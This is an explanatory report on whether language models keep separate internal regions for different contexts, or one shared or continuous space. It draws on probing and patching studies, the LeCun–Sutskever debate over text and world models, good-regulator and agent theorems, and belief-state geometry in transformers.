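# Whether the world models learned by language models form separate regions that context switches between

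## What separate regions, a continuous space and a switch would mean

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Suppose such a model reads: "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." It should answer *blue* when asked about the real cup and *green* when asked about the painted one. Capable models do this easily. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used sentences of this form to look for the part of the computation that keeps the two colours apart.

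As with the cup, the facts a model needs depend on context throughout its training text. Every text has a source, meaning the process that generated it, such as a speaker, a genre or a fictional world, and sources contradict one another. A physics textbook and a fairy tale differ on what can fly, so a model that predicts both well must use different facts depending on the preceding text. Here, a switch is a change of context that makes the model use different facts or rules, whether the internal change is abrupt or gradual. Contexts might occupy separate regions inside the network, lie in one continuous space, or share one space in which a small tag marks which context a fact belongs to.

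### Activations, weights and the tools for studying them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes an activation, a list of numbers that we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. This space has 896 dimensions in the small open model Qwen2-0.5B and 4,096 in the larger OLMo-7B.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that compute activations in a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as

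h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_{ℓ−1} is the activation before the layer, h′_ℓ the activation after the attention step, and h_ℓ the result. Each layer adds something to what was already there. The running total is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the activation at the last word of a question about the cup can take in what came before. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on one token at a time and often retrieves facts that the model learned in training.

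Those learned facts, such as that Paris is in France, are standing knowledge. They are stored in the weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed afterwards. The blue cup is represented only in the activations that the model computes from the two sentences. Standing knowledge and the present situation can conflict, as when a prompt places Paris in Italy. The question of regions is mainly about activations, because a standard transformer applies the same weights to a fairy tale and a textbook, and the activations determine which stored facts it uses. A model could therefore have a single store of facts and still keep its activations for different contexts far apart.

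Researchers study activations mainly with probes, steering and patching. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from an activation. A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, and might output "blue" if the result is positive and "green" if it is negative. A good probe shows that the information is present, but Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it. Steering tests more directly whether the model uses the information. Researchers add a vector to the activation, often the difference between the average activations in two conditions, and watch how the output changes. Patching replaces an activation, or the part of it that lies in some subspace (a small set of directions), with the matching part from another input. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give an example in *Belief-reality separation lives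 in routing over a shared value slot*. The model is given a text in which Anna believes the cup is blue. When the researchers replace only one slice of its internal state with the matching slice from a text with a red cup, the answer changes to red.

### World models, whole and local

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and try out actions on it, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. The term "world model" has since acquired many meanings. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives it a definition that experiments can test.

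Let W be the world and X the data that some process of observation, α, produces from it. A network computes a function f from X to an output Y. Now cut the network in the middle and call the internal state at the cut Z, so that f₁ takes X to Z and f₂ takes Z to Y. The state Z contains a world model M if there is a simple function g from Z to M such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for each state w of the world, where φ is a simple or at least humanly understandable function that reduces the world to its simplified version M. Put in words: observe the world, run the network halfway, apply g, and the result is the same simplified picture that one would get by describing the world directly. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. W is a living room, X is what the camera records, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. For the cup, M might be a two-line record of the real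 colour and the painted one.

The function g has to be simple. If it could be arbitrarily complicated, it could do all the modelling itself, and any network that preserved its input would qualify. Good performance is not enough either. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see little use in crediting it with a model of the game.

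They add three conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read M from the input X. This is stricter than it looks, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of social relations and geography. A probe that finds such a map inside a network may have found something that was already in the data. In the cup example, finding the word *blue* in the activations would prove little, since *blue* is in the text. The network has to compute that blue goes with reality. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read M from the output Y. A network trained to label the sentiment of reviews will represent sentiment internally, but this doesn't count as emergent because sentiment can be read from the output.

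The third condition is that the model be *causal*, which means that M must predict some varying aspect of the output, including when a researcher changes the internal state by hand. The example is a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment, and the network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron did not determine every character, so the model was causal but not what Li and colleagues call *causally complete*, a standard they doubt anyone will meet for a system like ChatGPT.

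Their last definition matters most for the layout question. A *local world model* satisfies the same equation only for a subset W′ of the states of the world. They speculate that a contextual model of this kind is the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. In defining the term, they had in mind a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who gave a tuned language model descriptions of actions in a narrow domain and found internal representations of the resulting state. There was no evidence that the representation explained anything about other text.

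In that conjecture, "local" describes where the readout g works, which leaves open whether the representations occupy separate regions. Suppose g recovers the colours of real cups but fails on painted ones. The painted colours might be in another part of activation space, but they might equally be in the same part, either in a slightly rotated code or in exactly the same code with an added constant that makes g fail. It is also possible that no single model produces the behaviour. Li and colleagues accept that a network may mix a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, and Quanta Magazine reports a more sceptical view, that networks learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that do not form a consistent whole.

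### Three possible layouts

To compare the views, let z stand for the facts of a situation, such as the colour of the cup, and c for the context.

On the **separate-regions view**, different contexts use different, largely unconnected parts of activation space, each with its own contents. In the simplest version an activation is

h = μ_c + W_c z

where μ_c is the centre of the region for context c, and the matrix W_c fixes which directions encode the facts there. Between reality and painting both would change, and the directions in one would have no particular relation to those in the other. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit activations with an expression of this shape, using up to 32,000 regions that each have their own centre and a few directions of variation. Most earlier methods assumed one set of directions for the whole space. Their regions collect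 words and themes, though, such as the token "in" or the topic of movies, and a region of that sort need not hold a world model.

The **shared-space-with-tag view** keeps one format for facts and adds a small code for the context:

h = W z + t_c

The direction for blue is the same whether the cup is real or painted, and t_c marks which it is. Steele and colleagues state this view most clearly, with a "value slot" that holds the colour and a "router" that selects which colour a question retrieves. Both are continuous subspaces rather than discrete symbols. Their paper on belief places the selection at the time the question is asked and finds no tag on the stored value itself, so a "tag" need not always be attached to the fact.

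On the **continuous-space view**, all contexts lie in one space, and the model moves smoothly through it as the context changes. Popular science, historical novels and hard science fiction fall between a textbook and a fairy tale. This can be written as h = F(z, s), where s is a position that can take any intermediate value, and a small change in s changes F only slightly. Activations might then lie along a manifold (a curved line or surface in activation space), and the code for colour might rotate gradually along it.

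The tag formula is the region formula with the same matrix W for every context, so the distance between contexts doesn't show whether a model uses regions or tags. Regions and tags differ in whether the code for facts changes with context. A continuous space can also look like separate regions if few texts fall in the middle.

The hippocampus shows examples of all three patterns. Its place cells fire when an animal is at a particular spot, and together they form a map. *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin* (Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues, 2018) reviews what happens to this map when the surroundings change. When experimenters moved rats from a circular to a rectangular enclosure, the firing pattern in one did not predict the pattern in the other, as if each had its own map. When they kept the room and changed the colour or shape of the enclosure, many cells kept their places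 and changed only how strongly they fired, which resembles a shared map with a tag. When they lengthened a familiar box, the map often stretched with it. These findings aren't evidence about language models, but they suggest that the three views need not exclude one another, since the outcome in rats depended on what changed and by how much.

### Four tests and what can go wrong with each

Each view leads to different expectations about four measurements.

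| Test | Separate regions | Continuous space | Shared space with tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between contexts in activation space | Wide and nearly empty | Intermediate texts fill it | Confined to the tag's few directions |
| Carry-over of a code or rule to another context | Fails | Weakens with distance | Holds, apart from a constant shift |
| Step in the output on a path between contexts | Sharp | Gradual | Depends on how later layers read the tag |
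| Persistence: returning takes more evidence than leaving | Likely, if regions hold the model in place | Not expected | Only if the tag itself persists |

To look for a gap, a researcher collects activations from many texts in each context and checks whether the space between the two groups is empty. A common shortcut is to check whether a flat boundary can separate the groups, but in thousands of dimensions one almost always can. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can split any d + 1 points in every possible way, provided the points have no accidental alignments. With about twice as many points, it can still do this for half of all labellings. OLMo-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a flat boundary could perfectly separate 4,097 of them even if they were labelled by coin toss. Results on real data are similar. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on fitting probes, reports perfect separation of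 the training examples in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

A linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden variables through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. The random and trained networks differed in how much of the variation in their activations the two variables explained. That share levelled off near 0.2 in the random networks but reached 0.99 in a wide network trained with a penalty on large weights.

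A boundary is evidence of separate regions only if it also separates new activations and does so better than a boundary fitted to random labels. Even a real gap can result from the choice of texts. A researcher who samples only museum catalogues and physics textbooks will find a gap between the two groups of activations because the sample has no texts in between, and the groups may differ more in vocabulary than in facts.

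The carry-over test addresses the dispute more directly. For example, researchers can train a probe for colour on texts about reality, then apply it to texts about paintings. Neuroscientists use the same procedure to measure cross-condition generalization performance, which *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* defines as a linear decoder's performance on conditions absent from its training. Interventions can be tested in the same way. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied prompts that contradict a model's stored knowledge and looked for directions in activation space that govern whether the model follows the prompt or that knowledge. Swapping activation values along a direction learned on the same task closed 57% of the gap in source choice, compared with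 9% for a direction learned on another task.

A probe can fail to carry over between contexts even when they share a code. Suppose the tag view is exactly right and a probe w·h + b works on reality texts. On painting texts its result shifts by w·(t_painting − t_reality), which is the same number for every cup. If that number is large, the probe gives the same answer for all cups and its accuracy drops to chance, although the colour code has not changed. Subtracting each context's average activation before testing removes this problem. A code may also be reversed in the new context. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, a decoder was trained on a person's own position in a chase task to tell left from right. It scored 0.73 on the prey that the person was chasing and 0.32 on the other prey, where guessing would give 0.5. A score reliably below chance means that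 the axis is present but reversed. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed probe as weak evidence of absence, because the failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the chosen place.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, devised a direct version of the step test. They took activations A and B from two prompts, replaced A with the blend A + α(B − A), ran the rest of the model, and measured how far the output had moved as α went from 0 to 1. When the prompts were dissimilar, the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely moved, then jumped, then barely moved again. When the prompts were similar or the model was untrained, the output moved at a nearly constant rate as α increased.

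A model's output can jump even when the quantities inside it change smoothly. Suppose s is the model's score for *green* minus its score for *blue*, so that the probability of *green* between the two is 1/(1 + e^−s), and s rises evenly from −20 to 20. The probability stays below 1% for almost two fifths of the way, passes 99% within the next quarter, and then hardly changes. If we record only the more probable answer, it switches abruptly from *blue* to *green* at s = 0. A jump can also occur between two contexts that describe the same world. One of the pairs that produced a jump was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". Both describe the same house, and the jump separates two predictions about grammar. A jump between reality and fiction is therefore informative only if it is larger than the jumps found within reality and within fiction.

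Gradual change can also be misleading, because uncertainty could produce it even between fully separate maps. In one experiment that Latuske and colleagues describe, rats learned a square and a round enclosure and then entered boxes of intermediate shape, where their brains activated either the square's map or the circle's. Other laboratories have obtained different results. *Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference* (Sanders, Wilson and Gershman, 2020) explains this variation by supposing that the brain activates each map in proportion to the probability that the animal is in the matching environment. A language model might do something similar with a belief state, the probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden states of the source given the text so far.

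To measure persistence, one compares how much evidence it takes to move the model into a context with how much it takes to bring it back. *When Context Sticks* (2026) proposes a clean design that uses number problems. A prompt shows examples of a linear function, then of a quadratic one, and the experimenter counts the quadratic examples needed before the error approaches that of a prompt without the linear examples. If bringing the model back takes more evidence, it may seem to have settled into a region.

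In a transformer, a lag after a switch has a more ordinary explanation, because the old text is still in the context. The model computes each token's activations once and keeps using them, through attention, when it processes later tokens. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where a reader first takes the deer to be the object of *hunted*. The abandoned reading still influenced how models handled later sentences, about three quarters as much as a sentence in which the noun really is the object. Replacing the activations at *the deer* removed almost all of this influence in the largest models. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, found the same dependence on old text in dialogue. After a user had insisted on a wrong answer, measures that left the conversation in place, such as a retraction,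 restored normal behaviour in only two or three of 14 pairings of model and dataset, while deleting the turns in which the user insisted restored it in all 14. Even an ideal predictor would lag after a switch, because it would still take the earlier evidence into account.

A fairer test would remove the influence of the old tokens but keep the activations that came after them. If the lag remains, the later activations are carrying the old context forward. Ding saw signs of this when a later sentence corrected an earlier statement. The old value still influenced predictions in eight of nine models, and in most models that influence came from positions after the earlier statement. A region that holds the model's activations in place could cause this effect, but a tag that attention copies from one token to the next would also produce it.

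## LeCun's argument about text prediction and models of reality

One common argument that language models contain world models does not rely on experiments. The next word of a text often depends on how things are in the world, so a system that predicts text well must have learned how things are. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an early example of this reasoning, but he rejects the general conclusion. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the argument's clearest defender.

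### LeCun's position from 2021 to 2026

In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra argued that to complete "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna", a system must learn that lions or cheetahs can chase antelope or wildebeest there, whereas cats chase mice in kitchens. Through such exercises, it learns to represent the meanings of words and whole texts. They explained that the method suited text better than video because a model that can't tell whether the hunter is a lion or a cheetah can give every word in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video.

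They did not call the result a world model. A year later, in *AI and the limits of language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun granted that language models have "some genuine understanding". They argued that most questions have few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a system that regularly predicts the right one has to pick up skills such as explaining a joke. But they called language a low-bandwidth channel. People understand a sentence like "the box was in the pen" because they already know about boxes and playpens, and text conveys irregular shapes or a surfer's movements poorly. Browning and LeCun concluded that a system trained only on text would stay shallow, like a student who repeats a professor's jargon.

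In a March 2024 podcast interview, published as Fridman's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun answered "probably yes" when asked whether one can build a world model by prediction, but "most probably no" to building one by predicting words, because language does not contain enough information. He supported this by comparing the text that trains a language model with what a child has seen by the age of four. He has since repeated the comparison with different numbers, as Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*, an interview from after LeCun founded AMI Labs.

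| | March 2024 | Later interview |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Time for one person to read it | 170,000 years | 400,000 years |
| Flow of data from the eyes | 20 million bytes per second | 2 million bytes per second |
| Visual data in 16,000 waking hours | About 10¹⁵ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |

In the 2024 version of the argument, the child has received fifty times as much data as the language model. In the later version they have received about the same amount, yet LeCun draws the same conclusion, so it can't depend on the number of bytes. He also told Fridman that when a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the texture of the carpet, and the architecture he proposes in place of language models discards such details. A good world model would therefore discard much of what reaches a child's eyes, which is another reason to discount the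 byte count. Fridman raised a related objection, that language is already highly compressed and a byte of it may carry more information than a byte of video. These objections don't affect LeCun's 2022 claim about the kind of information in text, which is that people rarely write down things like how a cup feels as it starts to slip.

LeCun's 2026 statements focus on action. In April he told an audience that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In October he said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions, as Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. Later that month, he and Randall Balestriero posted a study reporting that a small model with good training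 data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026).

LeCun also told Fridman that language models "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan", and at least the first half of this is now out of date. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Lean community has verified the proof, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that Alpöge guided the work extensively over months.

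In the interview with Gamble, LeCun exempts mathematics and coding from his argument because, he says, reasoning in those fields is mostly manipulating symbols. The proof also doesn't show what text prediction alone can teach, because developers train such models further after the prediction stage.

Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. At Brown, LeCun defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. This report defined it earlier as an internal state from which a simple function can recover how things are. A network can meet this report's definition without meeting LeCun's. For example, it might represent that a cup is blue and at the edge of a table but fail to predict what a push would do. Evidence that a network has a world model in this report's sense therefore doesn't refute LeCun.

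### Sutskever's stronger claim

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sutskever told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that in teaching a network to predict the next word "we are learning a world model" (transcript in Thompson, 2023). He argued that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that compresses it well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". That month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, more categorically, that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality".

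Sutskever gave Huang the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to say the criminal's name. To predict that word, a reader must have followed the clues. Sutskever treats understanding as a matter of degree and says it grows as prediction improves.

Sutskever disagrees with LeCun most directly about whether text holds enough information. He pointed out that networks trained only on text learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, without ever seeing a colour. Facts about the visible world enter text slowly, so something that is hard to learn from a few billion words may become easy with trillions. He compared the relation between text and images to an exchange rate, and denied that there is a sharp line between what text can and cannot teach. This explains the colour case better than simply saying that text lacks enough information.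 It doesn't tell us how much text would be needed to teach surfing, though, and Sutskever himself told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

### The argument step by step

With its premises written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The next word of a text often depends on facts about whatever the text describes.
2. A system that predicts such words well must have internal states that track those facts.
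3. Language models predict such words well.
4. Therefore, language models have internal states that track facts about what texts describe.

Sutskever's version replaces "what texts describe" with "the world". LeCun's savanna example supports the first two premises, and the 2022 essay accepts something like the conclusion, but LeCun adds that texts leave out most of what matters about the physical world. Sutskever and LeCun therefore agree that predicting text requires some knowledge, but disagree about how much a model can learn about reality by doing it.

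The second premise is false as it stands. A system that looked up its predictions in a table of every possible 1,000-token text, with the correct next-token probabilities for each, would predict perfectly, yet none of its internal states would track lions or murderers. No real system could use such a table, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would need about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows. LeCun's 2024 estimate of the training text was only 10¹³ tokens, and a smaller table covering only passages from that text would fail on almost any new text. The premise therefore becomes plausible only for a system that has limited memory and still predicts well on texts it has never seen.

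Even then, a system can do well by using shortcuts instead of a world model. The word *lion* occurs near *savanna* far more often than *cat* does, so a program that only counts neighbouring words could pass LeCun and Misra's test. A harder test sentence would be "The lion escaped from the zoo and got into the hotel kitchen, where the (blank) chased the cook." *Cat* occurs near *kitchen* more often than *lion* does, so to answer *lion* the system has to keep track of where the lion went.

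Much also depends on what "well" means. Developers measure prediction by the average loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the number of bits of surprise per token over a text of N tokens. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on some class of facts. A model that lacks them spreads its probability evenly over ten candidates, while a model that has them gives the right word a probability of 0.9. On those tokens the second model saves log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 3.2 bits, but its average loss is only about 0.003 bits lower. A model could therefore come very close to the best possible average and still never solve a murder. Over 10¹³ tokens, on the other hand, even this small difference adds up to some 30 billion bits, so training does push towards learning the facts, if weakly. A low average loss is poor evidence that a model has learned any particular fact. Good predictions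 on the words that depend on that fact, in combinations the model has not met before, are much better evidence.

### What the theorems prove

Several mathematical results appear to show that a system must have a model of the world to perform well. The oldest is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, from *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970). A regulator, such as a thermostat, responds to the state s of a system with an action r, and s and r together produce an outcome z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimizing the entropy of z.

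If a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more common overall. The best regulators therefore produce the same outcome every time they meet a given state, and the simplest of them also takes the same action every time. Its action is thus a function of the state, r = h(s), and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

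That is a very weak sense of "model". The giant table satisfies it, since it gives one response to each input. So does a regulator that takes the same action in every state, if that action is best. Applied to a language model, the theorem would show only that its predictions depend on the text.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) strengthens the result by adding a delay: the regulator makes its observations before it learns which of many tasks it has to do. If the possible tasks are varied enough, it must retain everything that the observations imply about the system. A language model is in a similar position when it reads a story before it sees the question. However, a word-for-word copy of the observations also retains everything, and a transformer can look back at earlier tokens through attention, so it need not work out where the lion is until someone asks.

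Two newer theorems concern agents, systems that choose actions to reach goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models*, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024), shows that if an agent's choices stay close to optimal under a large enough set of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from those choices. Such a change could be someone fixing a variable at a new value. The reconstruction becomes exact as the agent becomes optimal. The proof assumes that the agent knows what has changed, that its decision does not influence the other variables on which the payoff depends, and that different environments call for different decisions. A language model whose test texts resemble its training texts faces no such changes, so the theorem does not cover it.

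In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt (2025) dropped the need for changes and relied on long goals instead. To find out how often an action leads to a certain state, they let the agent choose between two goals: having the state follow at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. A competent agent changes its preference when k passes the number of successes it should expect, so they can estimate the probability from the value of k at which it switches. The longer the goals the agent can handle, the more precise the estimate. The theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes.

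The 2025 result assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Text prediction fits these assumptions badly. The reader of a detective novel, for example, doesn't see the full state. If we treat the text itself as the environment, the theorem guarantees only a model of next-token probabilities, which a language model already outputs. The theorem fits modern systems trained to complete long tasks better, though real tasks rarely meet its conditions on the environment.

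### Why the argument leaves the layout open

Three language models could each learn everything LeCun and Misra asked for, and give exactly the same probability to every word, but organize what they learned differently. One might have separate regions, so that the word *savanna* moves its activations to a part of the space with lions and wildebeest, and *kitchen* moves them to a part with cats and mice. Another might use the same code for hunters and prey everywhere, plus a small tag for the place that determines which animals it predicts. The third might have a continuous space, with game lodges, farmyards and suburban gardens between the savanna and the kitchen, and the probability of *lion* falling gradually along the way.

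The same is true of any behaviour, however impressive. Let f₁ and f₂ again be the two halves of a network, and let T be any transformation of the activations between them that can be undone. Then, for any text x,

f₂(f₁(x)) = f₂(T⁻¹(T(f₁(x))))

A second network could compute T(f₁(x)) in its first half, then undo T and apply f₂ in its second half. It would give the same output as the first network for every text, but its activations might be arranged quite differently. T could move all the kitchen activations far from the savanna ones, or rotate the code for size only in kitchens, as long as it maps no two activations to the same point. The agent theorems can't distinguish these networks either, because they reconstruct the model from the agent's choices.

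Real networks can't use just any T, since each layer computes only certain functions and training favours some solutions over others. One argument for sharing is that it avoids duplicate learning. A lion is larger than a mouse in both places, and a network with unrelated codes for the two places would have to learn twice how to use that fact. This argument is sensible, but it relies on a premise about how networks learn, which the argument from good prediction doesn't include.

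In a 2022 position paper on how to build autonomous machines, LeCun argued for a single world model on grounds of economy. VentureBeat quotes the paper's hypothesis that humans and animals have one "world model engine", which they configure for the task at hand, so that knowledge can pass from one task to another. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a machine with six modules, one of which, the configurator, sets up the world model for each task. A single configurable engine is closer to a shared space than to separate regions. But LeCun offered it as a hypothesis about brains and a design for a different kind of machine, so it is not evidence of how knowledge is organized in today's language models.

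The savanna example also involves only a mild switch, because its facts don't conflict. Lions hunt wildebeest on the plains and cats hunt mice indoors, and both facts fit into one consistent description of the real world. A language model with a single world model could answer correctly about each place by taking the location into account. An argument for separate world models would have to rely on texts that contradict each other.

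### Text also describes worlds that do not exist

Such texts are common, and they are a problem for Sutskever's version of the argument. The events in the detective novel never happened. To predict the name on the last page, a model has to keep track of an invented village, and it also helps to know that crime writers seldom make the most obvious suspect guilty. If there is an "underlying reality" behind that name, it is the novelist writing the book. Sutskever's other phrase, the process that produced the text, is more accurate because that process includes what authors believe, want and make up.

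Mistakes in text have the same effect. If a student's essay assumes that heavy objects fall faster, a model that relied on the correct law would predict the next sentence badly. Two newspapers may give incompatible accounts of the same battle, and a good predictor has to continue each account consistently. Training therefore rewards a model for representing many described worlds, whether or not they are real. The weaker version of the argument's conclusion still holds, but it gives the real world no special status.

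Reality still has a practical advantage over invented and mistaken worlds, because most of their facts come from it. A cup dropped in a fairy tale usually falls and breaks. A model can learn ordinary physics from all kinds of text and then learn the exceptions, such as flying carpets, for particular stories.

The forum post *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the variety of sources. It argues that language models contain many implicit models of the world and switch between them as the context changes, much as an improvising actor switches characters. In a discussion below the post, its author calls the result "a bunch of fragments". The post doesn't treat having several models as a fault in itself, since people have them too. A physicist treats a falling object as a problem in ballistics or heat transfer depending on the question, and a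 biologist thinks about hormones without working through the chemistry. But people know when each model applies, and the author doubts that language models do.

The post's example is a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball from the Harry Potter novels. The author suspects that a model able to answer it has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality. A physicist replied that GPT-3.5 did keep to the boundary, since its answer placed bludgers in "the Harry Potter universe" and stated that it had no specific information about their magical properties. The model had applied real physics to an object it labelled as invented. A shared space that tags objects as invented would make that easy, but two separate regions could produce the same answer if both contained the formula for kinetic energy.

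## What an ideal predictor of mixed text would represent

A model that predicts text about many different worlds has to infer which world the current text describes and what state that world is in. If we know exactly how the text is generated, we can calculate what an ideal predictor would have to track. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) did this calculation for text that mixes several sources, then looked for the same information in a small transformer. All three work at Simplex, a research group that applies the theory of optimal prediction to neural networks.

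They assume that a single source produces each entire document. As a result, one document, however long, never shows the statistics of the whole collection, which is what "nonergodic" means here. Reading more of a tax manual, for example, does not reveal the statistics of novels. Early in a document, though, a reader may not be able to tell which source produced it. A text that opens with "Do not make" could be a Reddit post or an instruction manual.

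### Two coins

Suppose that coin A gives heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.3. Someone secretly picks one of them at random and tosses it over and over, and the list of results is the document. After h heads and t tails, the probability that the coin is A is

P(A | h, t) = 0.8^h · 0.2^t / (0.8^h · 0.2^t + 0.3^h · 0.7^t)

The numerator depends only on coin A. Coin B enters through the denominator, which makes the two probabilities add up to one. The formula is easier to follow as log-odds:

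ln(P(A)/P(B)) = h ln(0.8/0.3) + t ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.98h − 1.25t

Each head adds ln(8/3), about 0.98, to the log-odds of coin A, and each tail subtracts about 1.25. After three heads the log-odds are 2.94, so A is 95% probable. The best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is the average of the two coins' chances of heads, weighted by the probability of each coin, which is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.775.

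An ideal predictor's information about the coin is thus one number between 0 and 1, the probability of A. Across documents, the values of this number separate into two groups as the predictor sees more tosses. After five tosses, the probability is between 5% and 95% in 57% of documents. After 20 tosses, it is in that range in only 4%, and in nearly all the rest it is close to 0 or 1. A researcher would therefore find a wide gap between the two contexts in activations sampled only from late in each document, but hardly any gap in activations sampled from the openings.

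Persistence can arise just as easily. Suppose the first 20 tosses are all heads and tails follow. The log-odds have reached 19.6 by then, so the predictor favours B only after 16 tails. This is correct if the coin can't change, because a document with 20 heads and 15 tails is more likely to come from A.

Now suppose that before each toss, someone swaps the coins with probability 0.01. After a long run of heads, the probability of A levels off at 99.4%, because a swap may have just happened. Three tails then lower it to 54% and a fourth lowers it to 25%, so four tails are enough to make the other coin more likely.

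The lag therefore depends on the probability the predictor assigns to a change of source. A language model could learn this probability from its training text, where news reports quote speakers and novels contain letters. Slow recovery from an earlier context is evidence of separate regions only if it is slower than an ideal predictor's, and nobody knows how to calculate how quickly an ideal predictor would recover on natural text.

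### Sources with hidden states

Unlike in a series of coin tosses, order matters in a story, because what happens next depends on what has happened so far. A hidden Markov model is a simple source with this property. It has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

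One such source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. It has three hidden states, one for each kind of digit that can come next. A reader who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the reader then sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, because the random digit is 1 only half the time. The reader now gives a probability of 2/3 to the next digit being random and 1/3 to it being the fixed 0. If a second 1 follows, it must be the random digit, so the next digit will be 0.

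These probabilities are the reader's belief state. To write the general rule, let T^(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits token x and moves to state j. If the belief state b is a row of probabilities, then after token x it becomes

b′ = b T^(x) / (b T^(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries above it. That sum is also the probability that the predictor gave to x in advance. In the example the source has three states, but the reader can pass through seven different belief states. Prediction is harder than generation, because the reader has to infer what the source has no need to infer.

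In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers contain belief states. They trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the beliefs of an ideal predictor, and the fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional residual stream. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which text, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone could not have created the pattern.

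They also used a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs, with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.95. They matched the distances between next-token forecasts much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The network kept distinctions that don't affect the next-token forecast, although it was trained only to predict the next token. It spread this information over several layers, and the last layer alone did not contain all of it.

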